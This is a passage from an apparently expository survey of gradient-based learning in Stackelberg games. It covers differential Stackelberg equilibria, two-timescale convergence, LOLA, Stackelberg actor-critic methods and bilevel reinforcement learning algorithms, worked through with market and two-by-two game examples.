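Gradient methods find points that are optimal only among their neighbours, so they need a local version of the Stackelberg solution. Fiez and colleagues introduced one. In the form that later papers use, a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if

$$\nabla F(x^*)=0,\qquad\nabla_yu_F(x^*,y^*)=0,\qquad\nabla^2F(x^*)\prec0,\qquad\nabla^2_{yy}u_F(x^*,y^*)\prec0.$$

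The symbol $\prec0$ means negative definite, so the payoff curves downward in every direction. The best response inside $F$ is the local one from the implicit function theorem. In the market, the two second derivatives at (6, 3) are −1 and −2, so the point qualifies.

A differential Nash equilibrium replaces the total derivative in these conditions with the leader's partial gradient. Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* that the two notions coincide when the players have the same payoff, as the envelope argument suggests.

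Kudo and Akimoto object that the follower in a differential Stackelberg equilibrium may not be playing a best response. Suppose the follower's payoff is $-(y^2-1)^2+y/2$, which has a peak of −0.48 near $y=-0.93$ and a higher peak of 0.51 near $y=1.06$. The leader's payoff is $-x^2-y$. The pair (0, −0.93) meets all four conditions and gives the leader 0.93. A follower that maximised its payoff would choose 1.06, and the leader would get −1.06. A follower that learns by gradient steps may well stay on the lower peak, so the equilibrium can describe where such a pair of learners ends up. But it can be a badly wrong forecast of what the leader would earn against a fully rational follower.

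### When the updates converge

Fiez and colleagues analysed the leader's update against two kinds of follower. If the follower plays an exact best response at every step, the leader is simply climbing $F$ with noisy estimates of its slope. They proved that the leader then converges, with probability one, to a local Stackelberg solution. The proof requires smooth derivatives, a bounded total derivative, noise that averages to zero and a follower's Hessian that is invertible everywhere. The leader's step sizes $\eta_k$ must also satisfy

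$$\sum_k\eta_k=\infty,\qquad\sum_k\eta_k^2<\infty.$$

Under the first condition the leader can travel any distance, and under the second the accumulated noise dies out. Steps of $1/k$ meet both.

A follower that is still learning takes only one gradient step each time the leader does:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta_{L,k}\big(D(x_k,y_k)+\text{noise}\big),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta_{F,k}\big(\nabla_yu_F(x_k,y_k)+\text{noise}\big).$$

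Here $D$ is the formula for the total derivative, evaluated at the follower's current strategy. It equals the slope of $F$ only if that strategy is a best response, so the leader must learn slowly enough for the follower to catch up. Fiez and colleagues use timescale separation, in which the ratio of step sizes $\eta_{L,k}/\eta_{F,k}$ shrinks to zero. The leader's strategy is then almost constant while the follower adapts, so the leader can treat the follower as already settled. In their duopoly simulation, the leader's step size was $1/k$ and the follower's was $1/k^{2/3}$, so the leader's was a tenth of the follower's at step 1,000 and a hundredth at step 1,000,000.

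The global version of this theorem makes two strong assumptions. Whatever the leader plays, the follower's gradient ascent must lead to the same response from every starting point, and gradient ascent on $F$ must lead the leader to a single solution. A local version drops these requirements but assumes that both players start close enough to a stable equilibrium, which a user training two neural networks cannot check in advance.

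They also bounded the probability of drifting away within a finite run. Suppose the players have come close to a stable differential Stackelberg equilibrium by step $n_0$. After some further steps, the follower stays within $\varepsilon$ of its best response from then on, with probability at least

$$1-\sum_{n\ge n_0}\Big(c_1e^{-c_2\sqrt{\varepsilon/\eta_{F,n}}}+c_3e^{-c_4\sqrt{\varepsilon/\rho_n}}+c_5e^{-c_6\varepsilon^2/\beta_n}\Big).$$

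Here $\rho_n$ is the ratio of the two step sizes, $\beta_n$ is a weighted maximum of the follower's past steps, and the $c$'s are positive constants. A similar bound with one more term holds for the leader. The proof compares the noisy path with the smooth curve that infinitely small steps would trace, then adds up the chances of a large deviation over all later intervals.

The bound is weak in practice. With the duopoly's step sizes and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the quantity $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\rho_n}$ is $0.1\,n^{1/6}$, which reaches 1 only after a million steps. Unless the constants are very favourable, the sum exceeds 1 for any run of ordinary length. The bound also applies only once the players are near the equilibrium, so it does not estimate how long they take to get there.

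The simulation results were better than the bound guarantees. In the duopoly, moving from the Nash to the Stackelberg quantities described in the previous section cuts the follower's profit from 1,133 to 676, a far larger change than the leader's gain. In a second game, each player chooses an angle $z_i$ and wants to be near $\pi/8$ but far from the other player. The payoff is $\alpha_i\cos(z_i-\pi/8)-\cos(z_i-z_j)$, where $\alpha_i$ is 1 for the leader and 1.3 for the follower. A pair of angles is a point on a torus, which gives the game its name.

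| Solution | Leader's angle | Follower's angle | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.78 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Stackelberg | −0.53 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.05 |

The leader moves towards the spot both prefer and pushes the follower away from it. Each solution has a mirror image on the other side of $\pi/8$, and the starting point determined which one the players reached. The follower's step sizes of $1/\sqrt{k}$ shrink too slowly to satisfy the theorem's condition on squared step sizes, but the players converged anyway.

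In *Learning in Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, Das, Nortmann and colleagues extended the two-timescale analysis to general-sum Markov games. They gave the follower a bonus for randomising, so that it has a unique best response to every leader policy. They proved that the policies converge to a stationary point of the leader's objective, where the total derivative is zero but which may not be a maximum.

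Their proof assumes that the follower's Hessian is always invertible, which takes some care to ensure. They use softmax policies, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its own parameter. Adding the same number to every parameter in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the payoff is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse until someone removes the redundancy. Without the bonus, a follower with one best action would also push that action's parameter towards infinity and never reach a point where the slope is exactly zero.

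### False rest points and cycles

Fiez and colleagues warn that outside zero-sum games their coupled updates may cycle, or may converge to a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. The combined update is generally not the gradient of any single function, so following it need not steadily improve any one objective.

A small game shows both problems. The leader's payoff is $2xy+\tfrac52y^2$ and the follower's is $xy+\tfrac12y^2$, with each strategy between −1 and 1. The follower's second derivative is +1, so its payoff is lowest where its slope is zero. The formula for $dy^*/dx$ still returns a number, −1, and the players move in the directions

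$$D(x,y)=2y-(2x+5y)=-2x-3y,\qquad\nabla_yu_F(x,y)=x+y.$$

Both are zero at the origin. If both players use a step size of 0.1, they spiral in towards it, and their distance from it shrinks by about 5% a step on average. But when $x=0$, the follower gets $\tfrac12y^2$ and the leader gets $\tfrac52y^2$, so $y=0$ is the worst response for both.

If the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader, the players move away from the origin. If it learns exactly twice as fast and the steps are very small, they circle the origin indefinitely. Timescale separation therefore also makes a false rest point like this one unstable. The required ratio of learning rates depends on the second derivatives, so a ratio that works in one game may fail in another.

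In zero-sum games the problem goes away. The derivative of $D$ with respect to $y$ at a rest point is

$$\frac{\partial^2u_L}{\partial x\,\partial y}-\frac{\partial^2u_F}{\partial x\,\partial y}\Big(\frac{\partial^2u_F}{\partial y^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2u_L}{\partial y^2},$$

which cancels when $u_L=-u_F$. Small errors by the follower then leave the leader's update unchanged to first order. The point can attract the players only if each one's own second-order condition holds, so Fiez and colleagues could prove that every stable rest point of a zero-sum game is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

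### The cost of second derivatives

A follower whose policy has 70,000 parameters has a Hessian with 4.9 billion entries. The leader can avoid writing it down by solving the linear system

$$\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J_F\,v=\nabla_\phi J_L$$

for the vector $v$ and subtracting $\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J_F\,v$ from its partial gradient. The conjugate gradient method builds up $v$ from products of the Hessian with one vector at a time. Each product costs about 1.5 times as much as an ordinary gradient. Zheng and colleagues used ten rounds, which made a leader update about 15 times as expensive as usual, and remark that five rounds are often enough. Training took only about twice as long overall, because most of the time went into simulating the environment.

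The system may also have no stable solution. Neural networks make the follower's payoff nearly flat in some directions, and dividing by a curvature close to zero produces enormous updates. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant $\lambda$ from the curvature in every direction, replacing the Hessian with $\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J_F-\lambda I$. The leader then behaves as if the follower paid a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi\|^2$ for large parameters. As $\lambda$ grows, the update approaches the partial gradient, so the leader gives up part of its advantage in return for stability. In the market, the reaction the leader expects to each extra unit shrinks from $1/2$ to $1/(2+\lambda)$, and it stops at a different output:

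| $\lambda$ | Expected cut by the follower | Where the leader stops | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 18.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.80 | 17.28 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 4.29 | 16.53 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 4.05 | 16.10 |

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on its size relative to the follower's curvature, which is 2 here. Published experiments have used values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 5,000, which are hard to interpret without the corresponding curvatures.

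In reinforcement learning the leader must also estimate these terms from play. The vector $\nabla_\phi J_L$ is an ordinary policy gradient with the leader's rewards and the follower's action probabilities. The mixed derivative is harder. Let $R_F$ be the follower's discounted reward over a whole trajectory. Differentiating the expected reward once for each player gives

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J_F=\mathbb{E}\Big[R_F\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\mu_\phi(b_t\mid s_t)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big].$$

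Each sum has one term for every time step, so their product is very noisy in long games. The follower's Hessian contains a similar product. Loftin and colleagues cite the heavy computation and this variance as one reason to avoid second derivatives.

Some error remains after averaging because the formula inverts an estimate. Suppose the leader in the market estimates the follower's curvature as −1 half the time and −3 the other half. The average is correct at −2, but the average of the inverses is −0.67 instead of −0.5, so the leader overestimates the follower's reaction by a third. Multiplying several estimates from the same trajectories adds more bias. Zheng and colleagues suggest restarting the simulator to get independent samples for each factor, which removes the bias from the products but not from the inverse. The convergence theorems assume unbiased estimates, so they do not strictly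 cover the algorithms used in practice.

### Anticipating a single step

Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, avoids the inverse. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for agents that learn alongside one another. Instead of asking where the follower will settle, the learner asks where the follower will be after one gradient step of size $\eta_F$. In the form that Fiez and colleagues analyse, its update is

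$$x\leftarrow x+\eta_L\Big(\nabla_xu_L+\eta_F\,\nabla^2_{xy}u_F\,\nabla_yu_L\Big).$$

This is the total derivative with the follower's step size in place of the negative inverse Hessian. If the follower took Newton steps, which divide the slope by the curvature, the two updates would be the same.

The substitution changes the point to which the players converge. In the market, a LOLA leader expects the follower to cut output by $\eta_F$ for each extra unit the leader produces, so the leader converges to $6/(1.5-\eta_F)$. With $\eta_F=0.1$ it produces 4.29, which is neither the Nash nor the Stackelberg quantity. A regularised leader with $\lambda=8$ converges to the same quantity, as does the previous section's leader if it waits for one follower update before measuring its profit. With $\eta_F=0.5$ the LOLA leader happens to reach the Stackelberg quantity, 6. With $\eta_F=0.8$ it overestimates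 the follower's cut, produces 8.57 and earns 14.69, less than at the Nash equilibrium.

A LOLA learner's final strategy thus depends on how fast its opponent learns. This suits an agent that wants to influence an opponent that is still learning, but a leader looking for its best commitment needs the follower's eventual response. The two aims conflict less in zero-sum games, where LOLA has the same rest points as learning with the partial gradients and changes only the path towards them.

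### An actor that leads its own critic

The best-known early use of the total derivative in reinforcement learning is the actor-critic game of Zheng and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, in which the actor usually leads and the critic follows. Both players are parts of a single agent, and because one program trains them, the follower's parameters are already available to the leader.

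The actor maximises $J(\theta,w)=\mathbb{E}[Q_w(s,a)]$, the expected value that the critic assigns to its actions. The critic maximises $J_C(\theta,w)=-\mathbb{E}[(Q_w(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a))^2]$, its negative mean squared error. An ordinary actor treats the critic's estimates as fixed, whereas a leading actor accounts for how the critic will revise them when the policy changes. If the critic could match the true values exactly, the leading actor's objective would be the agent's true expected reward.

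The difficult term is the effect of the policy on the critic's error. Writing $\delta_0=Q^{\pi}(s_0,a_0)-Q_w(s_0,a_0)$ for the error at the first step, their policy gradient theorem gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_C=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta_0^2\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_0\mid s_0)+2\delta_0\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\,Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The theorem's statement omits the factor of 2 that appears in its proof. The term in $\delta_0^2$ arises because a new policy picks different first actions, on which the critic may be more or less accurate. The sum arises because the new policy also changes what happens later, and therefore the true values that the critic is meant to match. Because the trajectories do not depend on the critic's parameters $w$, differentiating inside the expectation with respect to $w$ gives the mixed derivative that the leader needs.

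They tested the idea on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and making a robot walk. With a basic actor-critic algorithm, the Stackelberg version did best on every task when the critic took several steps per actor step. On the pole-balancing task, the Stackelberg version with one critic step per actor step beat the ordinary algorithm with 80. They also modified deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns from stored experience. Performance improved on every task when the actor led, and on all but the two-legged walker when the critic led. Soft actor-critic, which rewards the actor for randomness, gained little.

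Making the actor the leader worked better than making the critic the leader in all of these experiments. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the critic's squared-error loss, whose curvature makes the critic's best response easy to approximate. They used $\lambda=500$ on the continuous tasks, so the gains there come from some mixture of the total derivative and the partial gradient. *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning* (2023) applied the same regularised update to learning from a fixed dataset, again with the policy as leader and the value function as follower.

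### Early tests with two agents

*Stackelberg Policy Gradient* (Vu, Alumbaugh and colleagues, 2022) compared leaders, followers and simultaneous learners in zero-sum and general-sum Markov games. Leaders did better during training, but in a tournament between the trained agents, leaders and followers performed about as well as simultaneous learners.

This is less damaging to the method than it may appear. A leader's strategy is good because of how a follower adapts to it, and an opponent with a frozen policy no longer adapts. The market gives an extreme case. Suppose three firms have learned to produce 6 as leader, 4 as simultaneous player and 3 as follower, and each then meets a copy of every type:

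| Trained as | Profit against 6 | Profit against 4 | Profit against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (6) | 0 | 12 | 18 | 10.0 |
| Simultaneous player (4) | 8 | 16 | 20 | 14.7 |
| Follower (3) | 9 | 15 | 18 | 14.0 |

The leader comes last in a tournament between frozen policies, although its strategy is the best possible commitment. Such a tournament tests whether training has produced generally strong play. To test a commitment, the experimenter would have to let each opponent retrain against it.

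*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) added the total derivative to a standard multi-agent algorithm in which a shared critic takes both players' actions as input during training. The paper tested the resulting algorithm, ST-MADDPG, on three robotics games, all zero-sum.

In one game, a spring joins two carts, each balancing a pole, and each player tries to make the other's pole fall. With ordinary training, player 1 averaged 49.8 over 320 games, with scores from −877 to 920. With player 1 as leader, its average rose to 135 and its worst score was −87. With player 1 limited to 30% of its opponent's force, it did much worse under ordinary training, but as leader it was roughly equal to its opponent, averaging 4.57. These figures come from only four training runs per method, and the average of 49.8 between equally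 equipped players suggests that chance has a large effect on the results.

The second game has a one-legged hopping robot as leader and an adversary that pushes its foot. Over 20 training runs, robots trained as leaders averaged a reward of 5,114 against their adversaries, compared with 1,602 for ordinary training. Giving the adversary ten updates for each of the robot's, which approximates leadership with less computation, raised the average only from 474 to 522, and the difference was not statistically significant. That comparison used a different underlying algorithm with much lower scores throughout, so it does not isolate the effect of the total derivative. In the third game, fencing, most attackers stayed cautious under every training method. The two best attackers had trained as leaders and learned to lure the defender into an awkward posture before striking, but some other attackers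 trained as leaders were aggressive and did badly.

The zero-sum setting limits what these results imply for general-sum games. The previous section showed that the reaction term vanishes in a zero-sum game once the follower is at an interior best response. Any benefit must therefore arise before the follower reaches that response, for instance from less rotation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) trains its agent as the leader with the same formula, and the same limit applies to the extent that the adversary's aims are opposed to the agent's.

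The 2026 experiments of Kusaka, Kudo, Tanabe and their colleagues, described in the previous section, are more direct evidence about general-sum games, because the follower in those experiments had its own objective.

### What the leader has to know about the follower

To compute the total derivative, the leader needs the follower's current parameters and the second derivatives of its payoff. Yang and colleagues list the need for access to the opponent's parameters as a limitation of their method. Kudo and Akimoto add that the method trains both players centrally, so it does not apply to a leader that can only observe the follower's responses, unless that leader builds a surrogate model of the follower and differentiates through it.

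Fitting a model of the follower supplies the missing parameters, but the model must capture how the follower reacts to changes in the leader's action as well as how it currently behaves. If the leader in the market has always produced 4 and seen the follower produce 4, it cannot tell whether the follower never changes its output or produces $(12-q_1)/2$. The leader's total derivative is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it must vary its own output to tell which case it faces. A model also does not rule out that the follower is at a local maximum instead of its best response. The leader can search the model for a better response from several starting points, but this requires solving the follower's problem repeatedly.

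Loftin and colleagues do not use the model. Their leader randomly shifts each component of its strategy up or down by a small amount $\delta$, holds the new strategy for a while so that the follower can adapt, and then observes only its own payoff. It updates each component in proportion to that payoff divided by that component's shift. Loftin and colleagues proved that this method reaches a differential Stackelberg equilibrium under the same conditions as the method of Fiez and colleagues, as long as the follower gets close enough to its best response within each waiting period.

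The leader's ignorance makes its gradient estimate noisy. Suppose the leader in the market currently produces 4 and uses $\delta=0.5$. If it tries 4.5, it eventually earns 16.875, which gives an estimated slope of 33.75. If it tries 3.5, it earns 14.875, and the estimate is −29.75. The two estimates average exactly 2, the true total derivative, but a single trial gives almost no indication of it. Trying both outputs and comparing the profits would remove this noise in this example, but the leader would have to wait twice for the follower to respond.

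## Smoothed followers and bilevel reinforcement learning

The formula for the total derivative fails when the follower's payoff is linear in its own mixed strategy, as in the two-by-two game. The usual remedy is to add a small bonus for randomising to the follower's payoff. The follower then has exactly one best response to each leader policy, and that response changes smoothly with the policy. In bilevel reinforcement learning, the inner problem is the follower's Markov decision process, and most algorithms with proven convergence rates rely on such a bonus.

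### A single smooth response

Take one state in which action $b$ is worth $q_b$ to the follower. Suppose the follower also receives $t$ times the entropy of its mixed strategy $y$, so that it maximises

$$\sum_b y_b\,q_b-t\sum_b y_b\log y_b.$$

Entropy is zero for a pure strategy and highest when all actions are equally likely. The number $t>0$ is the temperature. At the maximum, the derivative $q_b-t(\log y_b+1)$ must be the same for every action, since otherwise the follower could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. Solving for $y_b$ gives the softmax

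$$y_b=\frac{e^{q_b/t}}{\sum_{b'}e^{q_{b'}/t}}.$$

The maximiser is unique because entropy is strictly concave. As the temperature falls, the follower's policy concentrates on its best actions. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* instead penalises the follower for departing from a reference policy. The follower's response is then the same softmax, with each action's exponential multiplied by that action's probability under the reference policy.

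In a Markov game the follower also counts the bonuses it will earn later. Write $r_F(s,\theta,b)$ and $P_\theta(s'\mid s,b)$ for rewards and transition probabilities averaged over the leader's random choices. The follower's soft Q-function satisfies

$$Q_F(s,b)=r_F(s,\theta,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s,b)\,V_F(s'),\qquad V_F(s)=t\log\sum_b e^{Q_F(s,b)/t},$$

and its best response is $\mu(b\mid s)=e^{(Q_F(s,b)-V_F(s))/t}$. Value iteration solves these equations as it solves the ordinary Bellman equation, and the solution is again unique.

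The derivative of the response follows by taking logarithms:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\mu(b\mid s)=\frac1t\big(\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)-\nabla_\theta V_F(s)\big),\qquad\nabla_\theta V_F(s)=\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b).$$

If a change in the leader's policy makes action $b$ more valuable relative to the follower's average action, the follower plays $b$ more often. When the leader affects only rewards, $\nabla_\theta Q_F$ satisfies a Bellman equation with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. The leader can therefore estimate this gradient by watching the follower play, without inverting a Hessian.

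The chain rule then gives the leader's total derivative. With time steps numbered $k$, a common discount factor and fixed starting states, it is

$$\nabla F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_k\gamma^k\Big[\tfrac1t\big(\nabla Q_F(s_k,b_k)-\nabla V_F(s_k)\big)Q_L(s_k,b_k)+\nabla r_L(s_k,\theta,b_k)+\gamma\,\nabla\log P_\theta(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,b_k)\,V_L(s_{k+1})\Big].$$

The first term is the follower's reaction, and the other two are the leader's direct effects on its own rewards and on the next state. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) derives this expression for a leader that can also influence where play starts.

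### The two-by-two game with a softmax follower

When the leader plays row 1 with probability $p$, column 2 is worth $1-2p$ more to the follower than column 1, so a softmax follower plays it with probability $\sigma$, the logistic function of $(1-2p)/t$. The leader's objective and its slope are

$$F(p)=1+p+2\sigma,\qquad\sigma=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2p)/t}},\qquad F'(p)=1-\frac{4\sigma(1-\sigma)}{t}.$$

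The jump at $p=1/2$ has become a slope, and the derivative now includes a warning that the follower is about to switch columns.

| Temperature | Best $p$ | Leader's payoff | Slope at $p=1/2$ | Starts above this $p$ lead to row 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 2.77 | −1 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 3.27 | −9 | 0.682 |
| 0.01 | 0.470 | 3.47 | −99 | 0.530 |
| 0.001 | 0.496 | 3.50 | −999 | 0.504 |

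Lowering the temperature $t$ brings the best commitment closer to the true optimum of 1/2, to within roughly $\tfrac t2\log(4/t)$. But the slope near the tie and the curvature at the peak both grow in proportion to $1/t$. At $t=0.1$, gradient ascent can settle at the peak with any step size below about 0.105. At $t=0.01$, the limit is about 0.010, so the leader needs smaller steps and less noisy estimates.

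Even with a smoothed follower, gradient ascent can end at the worse of two local maxima. At $t=0.1$, a leader that starts above $p=0.68$ climbs to $p=1$ and earns about 2, as it would against an exact follower. The reaction term has a large effect on the slope only near the tie. At $p=0.8$ the slope is 0.90, compared with 1 without that term. As the temperature falls, the range of starting points that lead to the better maximum shrinks from 0.94 to 0.50. Above $t=1$, the leader's payoff rises all the way to $p=1$, so the leader no longer gains by committing to anything else.

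For this reason the convergence theorems guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, and this can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the leader sets $p$ through a logistic function of a parameter $\theta$, as policy networks do. At $p=0.99$ and $t=0.1$, the squared derivative with respect to $\theta$ is below 0.0001, and the leader's payoff is 1.99.

### Estimating the derivative from the follower's behaviour

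The most direct approach is implicit differentiation. PARL, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the inverse-Hessian formula from the previous section. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal point out in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that PARL's convergence analysis assumes the leader can obtain all the required derivatives. Thoma and colleagues' hyper policy gradient descent (HPGD) also differentiates the follower's response, but it uses the softmax expression, so it needs only samples of play.

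Their leader may face many followers, or one follower in varying circumstances. A government choosing tax rates, for instance, faces households with different preferences. Each leader update has four steps:

1. Draw a follower type at random and let that follower train, by any method, until its policy is close to its softmax response.
2. Draw a state from a distribution that covers every state, and an action from the follower's policy.
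3. Run the follower's policy for a random number of steps and use the rewards to estimate $\nabla Q_F-\nabla V_F$ at that state and action.
4. Combine this with the direct effect and move the leader's parameters along the estimated total derivative.

After $T$ leader updates with step size $\eta$, the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen iterate is of order $1/(\eta T)+\delta+\eta$, where $\delta$ is the follower's remaining error. Choosing $\eta$ and $\delta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ makes the bound shrink at that rate, so reducing the expected squared gradient to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ leader updates. A follower using a smoothed form of Q-learning needs about $1/\delta^2$ iterations per leader update.

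A leader that controls the follower's training can sharply reduce the number of follower iterations. It usually stops the training early, occasionally lets it run long, and gives the long runs extra weight so that the average matches what long training would have produced. The expected number of iterations then grows only as a power of $\log(1/\delta)$.

In a test on a grid of four rooms, the leader could impose small penalties on the follower's moves to steer it through a chosen cell on the way to one of two goals. HPGD succeeded for both goals. A method that computed the exact derivative and another that only compared payoffs each succeeded for only one. Thoma and colleagues say HPGD did better because its noise let it escape a local optimum, but their theorem does not guarantee such escapes.

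### Penalising the follower's shortfall

Penalty methods avoid differentiating the response. They let the algorithm choose both policies and charge it for any payoff that the follower gives up. The algorithm PBRL, from *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, solves

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;J_L(\theta,\phi)-\kappa\Big(\max_{\phi'}J_F(\theta,\phi')-J_F(\theta,\phi)\Big).$$

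The bracket is the follower's optimality gap, which is zero exactly when $\phi$ is a best response, and $\kappa$ is the penalty weight. In each iteration, the algorithm first solves the follower's problem approximately for the current $\theta$. By the envelope argument, the gap's derivative in $\theta$ is the difference between two ordinary policy gradients of the follower's payoff, one at this solution and one at the current $\phi$. The algorithm then updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ together to raise the penalised payoff.

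The two-by-two game shows the effect of $\kappa$ even without smoothing. Let $y$ be the follower's probability of column 2. For $p\ge1/2$ the penalised payoff is $1+p+2y-\kappa(2p-1)y$. If $\kappa$ lies between 1/2 and 2, the only local maximum of this payoff is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, at $p=1/2$ and $y=1$. A search that starts at $p=0.9$ reaches it by first raising $y$, which incurs a penalty, and then lowering $p$ to remove the penalty. If $\kappa$ exceeds 2, the point $p=1$, $y=0$ becomes a second local maximum, with payoff 2.

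The general theory calls for much larger weights. To keep the follower's gap below $\delta$, it sets $\kappa$ to at least twice the leader's largest absolute payoff divided by $\delta$, which here is 800 for a gap of 0.01. An alternative penalty, which measures the gap state by state using the follower's optimal Q-values, needs a weight that grows only as $1/\sqrt\delta$.

A small gap in the follower's payoff can still cause a large loss for the leader. If the follower may give up 0.02, the leader can choose $p=0.51$ and still expect column 2, for a payoff of 3.51, but an exact follower would play column 1 and leave the leader with 1.51. With an entropy bonus of weight $t$, a follower policy with a small gap $\delta$ must be close to the true response, so the leader's error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\delta/t}$. This bound loosens as $t$ shrinks.

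PBRL needs about $\kappa/\varepsilon$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the average squared projected gradient below $\varepsilon$. The projected gradient measures how far a step would move the policies after the algorithm returns them to their permitted range. In ten randomly generated games with 100 states and five actions per player, both versions of PBRL gave the leader a higher payoff than independent policy gradients did. The version with the simple optimality gap gave the leader the highest payoff.

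Penalties can also recover the total derivative itself. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use a construction by Jeongyeol Kwon and colleagues that trains two copies of the follower. One copy maximises $J_F$ and reaches $\phi_0$, while the other maximises $J_F+cJ_L$ for a small $c$ and reaches $\phi_c$. The leader then uses

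$$\nabla_\theta J_L(\theta,\phi_c)+\frac1c\Big(\nabla_\theta J_F(\theta,\phi_c)-\nabla_\theta J_F(\theta,\phi_0)\Big).$$

In the quantity-setting market with the leader producing 6, the first copy produces 3 and the second $3-3c$. The leader's partial gradient is then $-3+3c$. The correction, which accounts for the follower's reaction without using second derivatives, is exactly 3, so the estimate is $3c$, while the true total derivative is 0.

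Sampling noise limits how small $c$ can be. The squared bias is of order $c^2$, but the method divides by $c$, so the variance from $B$ independent samples is of order $1/(c^2B)$. Keeping both below $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples per update, or $1/\varepsilon^3$ in total over $1/\varepsilon$ updates. Gaur and colleagues reduce the total to about $1/\varepsilon^2$ by evaluating both copies on the same trajectories, suitably weighted, so that most of the noise cancels in the difference however small $c$ is.

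### Softmax gradients for policy networks

Another difficulty is that a neural network may be unable to represent the exact softmax response. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) addresses this with approximate hypergradient optimization (AHO). In the paper's setting, the leader sets the follower's reward function through parameters $x$ but cannot change the transitions.

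AHO first improves the follower's policy network by policy gradient for a number of steps. It then learns two functions by a procedure like Q-learning, with the derivative of the reward in the place of the reward. One of them, $W(s,b)$, stands in for $\nabla Q_F$, and the other, $U(s)$, for $\nabla V_F$. Finally the leader samples trajectories, on which its payoff is $\ell$, and updates $x$ along

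$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_x\ell+\frac{\ell}{t}\sum_k\big(W(s_k,b_k)-U(s_k)\big)\Big].$$

This is the earlier total derivative with learned networks in place of the exact softmax response and value functions. It contains no inverse Hessian and no division by a shrinking $c$, so a batch of about $1/\varepsilon$ trajectories is enough for each update. With $1/\varepsilon$ updates, the total is about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Some error remains however long training lasts, because the networks may not fit the softmax response or the value functions exactly.

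The proof assumes that the follower's payoff satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current payoff and the best one. This prevents gradient ascent from stalling at a suboptimal policy. Gaur and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the policies are smooth and give every action positive probability, yet the gradient vanishes at a suboptimal policy. These properties therefore do not guarantee the PL condition, and the proof does not establish the rate for every game and network.

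Their own method does without it by penalising the follower for moving away from a reference policy. A strong enough penalty makes the follower's payoff concave near that policy, and they prove that training stays in this region with high probability. But the penalty must remain strong, so the follower in the theorem may behave quite differently from one that maximises only its rewards.

### Followers with constraints

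A follower may also face a safety or budget constraint. Its best response can then jump when the constraint begins to bind, and an entropy bonus alone does not guarantee a usable derivative for a policy network. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) instead redefines the leader's objective as the leader's expected payoff against the policy that a fixed, randomised learning algorithm returns.

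To differentiate this objective, they replace each reward and constraint signal the follower receives in training with a random two-valued signal that has the same mean. A signal $a$ between $-A$ and $A$ becomes $2A$ with probability $\tfrac12+a/(4A)$ and $-2A$ otherwise. For example, with $A=1$, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The leader's parameters then affect training only through these probabilities, so the leader can treat the follower's whole training run as one random trajectory and apply the ordinary policy-gradient identity to it.

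The estimate is unbiased even if the follower has many best responses, but it needs about $1/\varepsilon^8$ samples when $\varepsilon$ is both the follower's accuracy and the leader's stationarity error. In the other rows below, $\varepsilon$ bounds a squared gradient. All the rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Main assumptions | Cost | What approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPGD | Softmax follower trained to a set accuracy; smooth rewards and transitions | $1/\varepsilon^2$ leader updates | Gradient of the smoothed objective |
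| PBRL | Unique smoothed response; smooth values; every state reachable | $\kappa/\varepsilon$ iterations | Projected gradient of the penalised payoff |
| AHO | PL condition for the follower; locally stable response; leader sets rewards only | $1/\varepsilon$ updates, $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples | Gradient of the smoothed objective, down to the networks' error |
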